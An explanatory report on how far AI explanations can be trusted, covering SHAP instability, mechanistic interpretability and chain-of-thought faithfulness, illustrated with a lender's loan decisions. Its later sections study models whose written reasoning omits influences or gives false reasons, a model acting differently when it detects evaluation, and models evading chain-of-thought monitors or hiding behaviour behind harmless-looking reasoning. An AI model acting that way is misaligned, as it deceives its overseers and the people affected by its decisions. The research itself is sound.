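*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects models for which exact SHAP scores are misleading and calls for reassessing the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. The examples show that such errors are possible, but not how many published conclusions are wrong.

### Equally good models with opposite rankings

Scores can also change between training runs when inputs are correlated. Income and debt-to-income ratio carry much of the same information, so a model can predict default well by relying mainly on either. The random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training, may determine which one it relies on. Retraining on the same records with a different seed can therefore reverse their ranking and change the main reason given in a notice to a refused applicant.

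Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when good models disagree in this way. They call a ranking faithful if it matches the scores of the model in question, stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it puts one input of every pair above the other. (Completeness has a different meaning in Bilodeau's theorem.) Suppose one model scores income above the debt ratio and another does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one of them above the other, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps income on top for both models, so it is not faithful to the second.

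This proof depends almost entirely on its premise, so the practical question is how often good models disagree. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 tree ensembles with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated inputs was unstable, meaning that the less common ranking of the two appeared in more than 10% of the models. A dataset with hundreds of pairs can easily meet this criterion, since one unstable pair is enough. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for larger ones.

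In a breast cancer dataset with 30 inputs, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the importance ranking in 48% of comparisons between models. Of all pairs of inputs, 37% were unstable, but this fell to 23% when every model was scored on the same patients.

Correlated inputs do not always make importance rankings unstable. In 32,581 loans from the American lender Lending Club, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs and no instability, because one input in each pair was clearly more important. Tree ensembles trained without random sampling gave identical rankings for every seed, but some rankings became unstable again when the ensembles were trained on different subsets of the records.

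The proposed remedy is to train many models, average their SHAP scores and report inputs with indistinguishable averages as tied, which gives up completeness. Caraker and colleagues recommend at least 25 models, which in a German credit dataset reduced how often one pair of inputs reversed order from 40% to zero. But the two measures of tumour size still reversed order in 30% of comparisons with 25 models, and the paper's formula gives about 120 models for that pair.

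Averaged scores also show what models of this kind tend to rely on, rather than what the model that refused the applicant relied on. If that model relies much more on the debt ratio than on income, reporting the two as tied gives a stable result that is wrong for that model. Caraker and colleagues accept this trade-off, and suggest reporting the single model's scores with a warning when its individual behaviour matters.

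The central theorem needs no assumption beyond the existence of models that disagree, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. Other results in the paper need more:

- The claim that a pair's order is a coin flip assumes that the two inputs play interchangeable roles in the data.
- Exact ties after averaging assume an ensemble in which each correlated input dominates equally often.
- The formula for how much extra credit the dominant input gets assumes that scores are proportional to the number of tree splits that use each input. At a correlation of 0.9, it predicts a ratio of 5.26. In the paper's simulations with trees three levels deep, the measured ratio of splits was 1.30.

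### Attributions as a check for proxies

An auditor might use SHAP to find out whether the lender's model uses postcode as a proxy for ethnicity. Caraker and colleagues show that if postcode and income are correlated and about equally important, either one has an even chance of ranking higher each time the model is retrained. The auditor may therefore learn little about next year's model from this year's, even if the lender changes only the random seed.

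The coin flip does not apply to repeated audits of one fixed model. Exact scores with the same baseline are the same every time, and approximate ones vary somewhat. When Caraker and colleagues repeated KernelSHAP on a single neural network, 11% of pairs were unstable with 50 randomly chosen comparison cases, and 4% were unstable with 200.

Even a repeatable score can mislead an auditor, because a low score for postcode does not clear the model. By Bilodeau's theorem, a score near zero does not show that the output would stay the same if the postcode changed. If the model combines several weak proxies, each may get only a modest score. A company can also manipulate the attributions to hide its model's reliance on a sensitive input. A high score for postcode is still a good reason to investigate.

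### Different methods, same decision

Different attribution methods can give different scores for the same model and the same applicant. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attributions at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They cared most about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

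The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients. One test used a neural network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so inputs near the top of one tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 inputs. They disagreed severely on news articles, where most pairs gave fewer than 10% of the top words the same position.

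On images, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and another gradient method had a correlation of only 0.001. On the tabular data, the methods disagreed at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regression.

Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. A plain gradient measures the effect of a tiny change at the applicant's current values, while SHAP measures a contribution relative to a baseline. For f(x) = x at the average input, the gradient is 1 and the SHAP score is 0, and both are correct. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which method is correct usually makes no sense until the user has chosen what to measure. They propose that anyone who publishes attributions should also report the choices behind them, such as the baseline and how absent inputs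 were handled.

Practitioners rarely choose between conflicting explanations by measuring how faithful each one is. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and industry data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In about a third of cases, participants preferred a method for its theory or because it was newer, and in another third they chose the explanation that matched their intuition. In 23%, they said that LIME or SHAP was the right choice for tabular data, often without giving a further reason. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness.

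Choosing by intuition is the most worrying of these habits, because it favours plausible explanations even when they are inaccurate. If the lender's model relies on a meaningless branch code, an experienced loan officer will think the explanation that reveals this looks wrong and will prefer the one that puts income first.

### Questions that attributions answer well

Attributions are a reliable way to divide the difference between an output and a stated baseline among the inputs. Gradients correctly give the effect of very small changes. When inputs are correlated, their combined attribution is often more trustworthy than each input's share. The lender can say that income and debt ratio together added 0.25 to the predicted risk, even if retraining would change each one's share.

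The scores are also useful for finding things to check. Günther and colleagues consider exploratory analysis and debugging much less risky uses than legal or safety-critical ones. If the branch code gets a surprisingly high score, an engineer can change it in a few hundred records and see whether the outputs move. A misleading score at this stage wastes an afternoon of the engineer's time but doesn't cause anyone to be refused a loan.

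Attributions can also help explain changes across many applicants. Suppose the average predicted risk rises from 12% to 15% between two quarters. *ShapShift* uses Shapley values to divide such a shift among subgroups of applicants, so the lender can see whether it comes from, say, more applications by people with short job histories. For neural networks, the method first approximates the model with a small decision tree, and it reports how much of the shift the tree does not explain.

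## Explanations from a network's internal computations

Feature attributions connect a model's inputs to its output but leave out the steps in between. If the branch code gets a surprisingly high score, the lender still does not know how the network uses that code. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the network's internal calculations. Most of this research concerns language models, which the lender might use to summarise applicants' letters.

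*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the work as a cycle. Researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does and test it against the network's behaviour. If the hypothesis fails, they revise it or divide the network differently and try again.

### From activations to features

Many of a network's individual units are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts, so they are hard to interpret one at a time. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units.

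Suppose a layer has two units and must represent three concepts: debt, illness and divorce. After training, the numbers the units output, called activations, might be (1, 0) for debt, (0, 1) for illness and (0.6, 0.8) for divorce. Each unit then responds to two concepts, so neither unit has a clear meaning on its own.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any one input:

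z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here h is the list of activations, z is the list of features and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from the features. Training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. In the simplest version, σ replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error in the rebuilt activations. The second, λ times the sum of the feature values, discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the rebuilt activations less accurate.

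In the example, a sparse autoencoder could rebuild (0.6, 0.8) exactly as 0.6 of debt plus 0.8 of illness, or as 1 of divorce. Training favours the divorce feature because it gives a smaller total, 1 rather than 1.4. This is a sensible guess but can be wrong: if a letter mentioned debts and an illness in those proportions, the divorce feature would be active instead of the debt and illness features.

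To label a feature, researchers collect the passages of text that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. They often use another language model to do this.

Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses a long list of mostly inactive features, but it imitates a calculation by reading the input to one part of the network and predicting that part's output. Both are replacement models, which are more readable networks that researchers train to imitate part of the original and study in its place.

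### From features to a graph of causes

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced a way to trace how features lead to a single output token. The result is called an attribution graph. Most language models alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. The method works as follows:

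1. Train a transcoder to imitate all the MLPs. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.
2. Run the original model on a prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones.
3. Run the model again with the transcoder in place of the MLPs. Keep the recorded attention patterns fixed, and add a correction at each layer for the transcoder's error. The output now matches the original exactly.
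4. Calculate each feature's direct influence on each later feature, which is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them.
5. Remove the features and connections that contribute little to the output. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
6. Suppress or activate groups of features in the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph implies.

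Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capital cities to favour Austin. The graph also shows a direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce California's capital.

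Ameisen and colleagues also studied how the model adds 36 and 59. One path in the graph estimates the size of the answer and another works out its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the estimate and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. When they suppressed the 9 in 59, it answered 91, but the same logic would give 92. The account is broadly right, but nobody has identified which detail is wrong.

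### How much the graphs cover

The researchers selected these examples from their successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the findings captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the transcoder could replace the MLPs without corrections. In a small research model with 18 layers, the replacement left the most likely next token unchanged for 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match on ordinary text would probably be better. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku was larger, with 30 million features, but its normalised error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model's transcoder.

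A graph small enough to read leaves more out. Before pruning, even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A completeness score measures how much of the important influence in a graph comes from features instead of unexplained errors. For one prompt about an acronym, the score was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes and 0.70 for one with 55 nodes.

Progress since 2025 has been uneven. According to a November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, researchers can now download sparse autoencoders for models with more than 10 billion parameters, including Google's Gemma 3. These provide features but not the connections between them. Newer methods can find the circuit behind a model's response to a single everyday request without using a replacement model, but the circuit's parts are usually whole attention heads or MLPs, which are hard to interpret.

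Full attribution graphs are not yet practical for the most capable models. Training a cross-layer transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and Barez and colleagues call doing the same for frontier models intractable. Many current models are also harder to trace because they contain many alternative MLPs, called experts, sometimes 256 or more per layer, and select a few for each token. Changing an activation to test a hypothesis can change which experts the model selects later, so the researcher cannot easily tell which change affected the output.

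Long outputs multiply the work, because each graph explains only one token. If the lender's language model wrote a 300-token summary of a letter, people would have to read 300 graphs for a complete trace, and even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes manual analysis as the bottleneck and offers an automated way to group features. Its groupings had an average completeness of 0.83 on two circuits about capital cities. This result is promising, but it comes from one of the simplest behaviours studied in the field.

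### Where the replacement model differs from the original

The corrections in step 3 make the output match but don't explain how the model produced it. They appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no causes of their own. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model refused a request for password-stealing software that the user had disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request. This is a serious weakness for safety work, where unusual inputs matter most.

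The graphs also do not explain how the model forms its attention patterns, because they treat those patterns as fixed. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had marked B as the correct option, but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention. Ameisen and colleagues found that this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless" in many other cases.

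Two models can also produce the same outputs through different mechanisms. To check for this, the researchers made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. A graph is therefore better evidence about neighbouring steps than about a long chain of them.

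Barez and colleagues also conclude that a safety check that finds no mechanism for deception in the replacement model does not rule one out in the original.

### Features that depend on how researchers look for them

A longer list of features often divides one concept into several. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for "bank" that splits into "investment bank" and "river bank". This split is helpful, but others produce features that are too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active for all of them, but each feature they found was active for only some. Larger transcoders tended to have narrower features.

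Narrow features can also keep general ones from activating when they should, a problem known as absorption. For example, a feature for words that start with S may stay inactive for "short" because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. Anyone using the general feature to detect words that start with S would miss "short" without any warning.

Features also vary between training runs. Barez and colleagues report that retraining a sparse autoencoder on the same data with a different random seed often reproduces fewer than 50% of its features. Common features with clear meanings tend to reappear, while rare ones vary much more. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the broader subspaces the features cover are reproducible even when individual features are not. A claim about a group of related features therefore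 deserves more trust than a claim about a single feature.

Researchers can also mislabel features. Arithmetic allows an unusually strict check of labels, because researchers can test a feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled several features after reading only examples of text. They had labelled one "the answer ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be worse in less clear-cut subjects.

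Automated scores may not catch such mistakes. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites a study in which Heap and others trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The autoencoders' features received interpretability scores similar to those from trained networks. A good score shows that the label fits the text that activates the feature, but not that the network uses the concept.

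### Several accounts of one behaviour

The result of even a successful intervention may fit more than one explanation. Hu and colleagues distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does. If removing an attention head makes answers worse, the head might have stored a fact, retrieved it or passed it on. Later parts of the network can also partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies between inputs. The measured effect then reflects both the head's contribution and this compensation.

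Barez and colleagues describe how this uncertainty affected research on small networks trained on group operations, a type of abstract arithmetic. In 2023, a team published a detailed account of the algorithm the networks had learned. In 2024, a second team argued that this account was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader account that included them. The networks were all far simpler than a language model.

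Ideally, a circuit would be small, necessary for the behaviour and sufficient to produce it on its own. Barez and colleagues say that circuits rarely meet all three conditions, and typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. One reason is that two routes can lead to the same answer, as in the Dallas example, so neither may be necessary.

Researchers can narrow the choice by finding a test for which the rival accounts imply different results. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a part of the network performs, then predicting which later quantities should change after an intervention and which should not. This can eliminate wrong accounts, but it cannot prove that the remaining account is the only possible one.

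### What happens when the wording changes

A useful explanation should stay much the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. Ladner and Althoff tested this with published sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five model families. They compared the 20 most active features for a sentence with those for a paraphrase of it. In one example, the features for the original sentence concerned growing a pathogen in a culture, but after a small change of wording they concerned workplace culture. An auditor who relied on the features would have let a dangerous request through.

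The overlap between two lists is the number of features on both divided by the number on at least one. A value of 1 means the lists are identical. The table gives the average overlap across layers for the smallest change, replacing one word with a synonym, and the largest, having a language model rephrase the sentence.

| Model | Replacement model | Overlap, one synonym | Overlap, full rephrasing |
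|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 |

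Replacing one word with a synonym left roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features on the list, and a full rephrasing left roughly 5 to 14. The paper's most striking figures, losses of 73% and 95%, match the worst layer of the sparse autoencoder for GPT-2, an old model that did much worse than most of the others.

Ladner and Althoff point out that the original models may also respond differently to a paraphrase. GPT-2 predicted a different next token for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym. In those cases, a faithful replacement model should show different features. The overlap figures therefore combine errors in the replacement model with real changes in the original model, without showing how much each contributes.

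To separate the two, the researchers measured the replacement's error directly. They defined a region containing the activations from many paraphrases, then used verification software to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the error throughout that region. Retraining GPT-2's sparse autoencoder to keep this error small lowered the limit by about 90% at the layer they tested and reduced the average number of active features by 81%, to 13.9.

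The features themselves remained unstable. The software could guarantee only that 2 or 3 of the original 20 would stay on the list, whatever change was made within the region. This is a worst-case guarantee, so more may survive in practice. Ladner and Althoff attribute the remaining instability to GPT-2, which is plausible given how often its predictions changed. If they are right, better replacement models will not produce stable explanations when the model being explained is unstable.

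### Complete understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about what to do with methods this incomplete. Some want a full account of how a network works, which Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability. They argue that partial understanding cannot rule out a dangerous mechanism in the part nobody has examined. They accept that current tools fall far short, and propose starting with loose measures of success and tightening them as methods improve. If a full account would be too long for anyone to read, as Suzuki and Wang's theorem suggests, computers would probably have to check much of it.

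Supporters of pragmatic interpretability choose a defined task and use whatever method does it best, even if that method ignores the network's internals. For example, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behaved differently if it detected signs of an evaluation. Researchers found a direction in its activations linked to this awareness and suppressed that direction, which let them observe how the model behaved without the awareness. They could do this without knowing how the network recognised a test.

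The interpretability team at Google DeepMind moved towards this position after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, the team reported that linear probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than sparse autoencoders did, particularly for kinds of prompts that were not in the training examples. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers train on labelled examples to detect one property. The team then reduced its work on sparse autoencoders.

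That result is stronger evidence against using sparse autoencoders to detect a known property than against using them for exploration. A probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for. Barez and colleagues likewise recommend supervised methods such as probes for a known concept, and consider sparse autoencoders suited to discovering which features exist.

Evidence is mixed on whether looking inside a model helps at all. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which researchers used a model's activations to detect a deliberately hidden behaviour, of a kind that standard tests of outputs can miss. They also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and others, in which AI investigators with tools for reading a model's activations predicted its behaviour in changed circumstances no better than investigators with only transcripts of its outputs.

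The pragmatic approach has an advantage for organisations that have to make decisions now, because they can score each method on fresh cases and compare it with one that needs fewer resources. But a good score may not carry over to new conditions. For example, steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed direction to its activations, often work less well on related tasks, and there is no sign when they fail.

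The ambitious camp is right that such tools cannot show that something is absent. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to report what they examined, for example by saying that they found no deception circuit among the highest-scoring 10% of nodes and connections. A supplier that searched its model for features linked to ethnicity could tell the lender which features it had checked, but not that the model ignores ethnicity.

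## Explanations a language model writes about itself

A language model can also explain its answers in ordinary words, without a researcher examining its internals. Suppose the lender gives a language model an applicant's whole file, including letters and staff notes, and asks whether to approve the loan. Before answering, the model writes a few paragraphs weighing the applicant's income against past missed payments. This text, called a chain of thought, appears to give the lender the explanation it lacked.

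### Why written reasoning need not explain the answer

The reasoning a language model writes before its answer can be part of how it reaches that answer, because the model produces one token at a time and calculates each from the tokens before it. If a model writes that the third side of a triangle is 13 cm and then adds up the perimeter, it may well be using the 13 it wrote.

A model's written reasoning comes from the same opaque calculation as its answer, and nothing in ordinary training forces the reasoning to list what drove the answer. Training that rewards only correct answers does not check whether the reasoning is complete. Training that also rewards text people like may favour a tidy account over an accurate one. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, looked for this second effect by having GPT-4o score pairs of responses, as a stand-in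 for the scoring models developers use in training. GPT-4o strongly preferred responses that left out an influence on the answer to responses that acknowledged it.

A model can also give a wrong account when asked directly how it reached an answer. An attribution graph showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by estimating the size of the result. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

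### Testing whether reasoning mentions a hint

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard test of written reasoning. They gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position, such as option B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that option for the new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The pattern never appeared in the models' written reasoning, which instead gave arguments for whichever option they had picked.

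Most later versions of the test have four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted one.
4. Have a judge, usually another language model, decide whether the reasoning in each of those cases acknowledges the hint.

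One question in Chua and Evans's study asked which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. Without a hint, the model correctly chose the Mississippian culture. When given a hint that a professor favoured the Hohokam culture, one response said Mississippian seemed the best fit but that the model should respect the professor's choice. Another falsely stated that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds and did not mention the professor.

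The lender could run the same test on 1,000 old files that its language model recommends approving, adding to each the note "The branch manager thinks this applicant will default." Suppose 200 recommendations change to refusal, and the manager's view appears in the reasoning as the deciding factor in 118 of those cases. The acknowledgment rate is 118/200, or 59%. The other 82 applicants would receive reasons that omit the manager's note.

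Some of those 82 may not be failures. Chua and Evans found that 1–5% of answers change even without a hint, because of randomness or small differences in wording. At that rate, up to about 50 of the lender's 200 changes would have happened anyway, and in those cases there was no influence for the reasoning to mention.

### Measured rates

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering, do better on this test than ordinary language models. With the professor hint, Chua and Evans measured an acknowledgment rate of 59% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. Two other reasoning models reached 47% and 68%, while the best ordinary model reached 13%.

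How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the hint. When a black square marked the suggested option, the three reasoning models acknowledged it in 17–35% of cases. When the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", every model's rate was close to zero.

Chen and colleagues (2025) found lower rates for reasoning models across several kinds of hint, with 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended their test to 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than parameter count did.

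These studies used quiz questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to the lender's. They gave 15 models material that revealed a preference, such as liberal or conservative politics, and checked whether the models' answers followed it. The preference appeared either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool had supposedly retrieved. The models either read a plain summary of the preference or had to infer it from raw material such as emails.

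When an answer followed the preference, every model's reasoning recorded the decision to do so less often if the preference came from a retrieved document than if it came from a message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Every model also recorded the decision less often for raw material than for summaries. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them record it more often. An automated loan process would probably supply an applicant's letters as raw documents retrieved by software, the combination for which most models recorded the decision least often. But the study examined answers tailored to a person's views, so its exact rates may not apply to decisions about the person.

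The lender's staff may also see only the final answer and not the reasoning before it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint:

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained such words, although 93% of its reasoning texts did. Young searched for keywords, and some of them, such as "source" and "pattern", can appear in text that has nothing to do with the hint. The shares are therefore approximate, but accidental matches can't explain such a large difference between reasoning and answers. A short statement of reasons at the end of an answer is much weaker evidence than the full reasoning.

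### Disputes about the hint test

Published rates depend on who or what judges the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), three judges assessed the same 10,276 cases and produced overall rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 shows how far the figures for one model can spread:

| Study | Judge | Acknowledgment rate for DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A language model | 39% |
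| Chua and Evans, professor hint | A language model | 59% |
| Young | Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% |
| Young | Text patterns only | 91.6% |
| Young | Text patterns, then three language models | 94.8% |

The first two studies also used different prompts and hints, but the last three rows describe the same responses. Text patterns detect any mention of the hint, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer. For professor-style hints, this difference lowered the overall rate from 97.3% to 53.9%. It also changed the ranking of the models, with one falling from first to seventh and another rising from ninth to third. A lender can therefore learn little from a single rate quoted by a supplier unless the supplier also explains how the responses were judged.

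How often a model's reasoning flags misleading content also depends on which cases are counted. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) added misleading content to maths problems. This content turned a correct answer into a wrong one about equally often for GPT-4o (1.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (1.2%). Across all the problems, GPT-4o's reasoning flagged the content 13% of the time and Claude's 75%. But Claude's reasoning flagged it in only 10 of the 18 cases where it misled the model.

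Other tests edit a step of the reasoning and check whether the answer changes to match. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, examined what happens when researchers count only the problems that the model originally answered correctly. The measured rate then differs from the rate over all problems by:

Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Here A is 1 if the answer follows the edit, and C is 1 if the original answer was correct. Suppose a model solves 800 of 1,000 problems, and follows the edit in 720 of those and in 100 of the other 200. It then follows the edit in 82% of all problems and 90% of the solved ones, so the formula gives 8 percentage points. In Pan and Pan's main experiment, the difference was 7.4 points.

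A more basic objection is that leaving out a hint does not make the rest of the reasoning false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test mistakes incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning, and that any short text about a large network must be incomplete. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it omitted the hint. They also found that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer by changing which arguments the model writes down.

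If the omissions come from compression, the model should mention the hint in some other attempt at the same question. Zaman and Srivastava tested this by sampling many responses to each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for two others. Sampling more responses barely raised the chance when the hint was a black square or was hidden in the question's metadata.

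The objection is right about what the test measures, but it is less reassuring for a refused applicant, who receives one explanation, not 16. If the manager's note decided the case, an explanation that omits it is misleading even if every sentence is true. The response about the Hohokam not only left something out but also gave a false reason.

### Reasoning as a way to monitor models

The AI evaluation organisation METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a model's written reasoning can still reveal bad behaviour when it is incomplete. Its researchers noted that earlier studies used hints so simple that a model could exploit them without writing anything down. They therefore chose maths problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts and added clues of varying difficulty. One clue was an email that gave the answer as the solution to a brainteaser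 plus four. If the model then solved the problem, it had almost certainly used the clue.

In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the reasoning plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue. This standard is looser than the hint test's, because the reasoning could pass by working through the clue without saying that it was a clue. A separate language model, which saw the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of the runs that did not.

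This is strong evidence that a model's written reasoning is informative when the model needs it to reach an answer, but loan decisions are a harder case. A name or an address can influence a model without it writing any steps, much like METR's simplest clues. The detector also caught nearly all uses of those clues, probably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without proper working. A loan refusal rarely does, because many files contain plausible grounds for either decision.

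Newer models may also need written reasoning less. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than earlier models and can do many more tasks without a chain of thought. Google DeepMind has described Gemini 4 Argon as more challenging to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning is still legible. According to OpenAI, Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but this finding is based largely on tests that instructed the model to evade them.

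Davies and Bearman distinguish three problems that need different tests:

- The reasoning may justify an answer that the model had already settled on. Hint tests look for this.
- The model may need the extra tokens to calculate, while their meaning does not match the calculation. Researchers edit or remove steps to see whether the answer depends on them.
- The exact wording may carry hidden information. Researchers paraphrase the text and check whether performance falls.

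No leading developer reports a full set of such tests. Developers can also make the reasoning less useful by penalising suspicious reasoning in training, because models can learn to write harmless-looking text while the behaviour continues. A supplier that trained its model never to mention ethnicity might therefore remove the evidence of bias without removing the bias.

### The case against treating reasoning as an explanation

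*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* sets a higher standard than monitoring requires. The answer must depend on the written steps, and the steps must include every critical cause of the answer. The steps should also follow proper standards of reasoning, but the paper applies this condition less strictly because a model may actually have reasoned badly.

Besides the studies of hints, the paper cites others in which models made an error in one step and then silently used the correct value later, for example by calculating a side as 16 and then adding the correct 13. Anyone following the written steps would get a different answer. The paper's explanation is that a language model processes information along many routes at once, while text can describe only one sequence of steps. Much of the evidence for this explanation comes from smaller models.

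The paper defends applying this standard to models even though people also give reasons that did not drive their decisions. It argues that investigators can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, while users often accept a model's reasoning without checking it. In a review of 1,000 papers that used chains of thought, 21.7% had methods or safety claims that depended on the reasoning being faithful. For papers on medical AI, the share was 14 out of 35.

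The paper still supports using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all reasoning is faithful. They disagree mainly over how much an omission proves. Both recommend checking the reasoning with other methods.

### What the lender can infer from stated reasons

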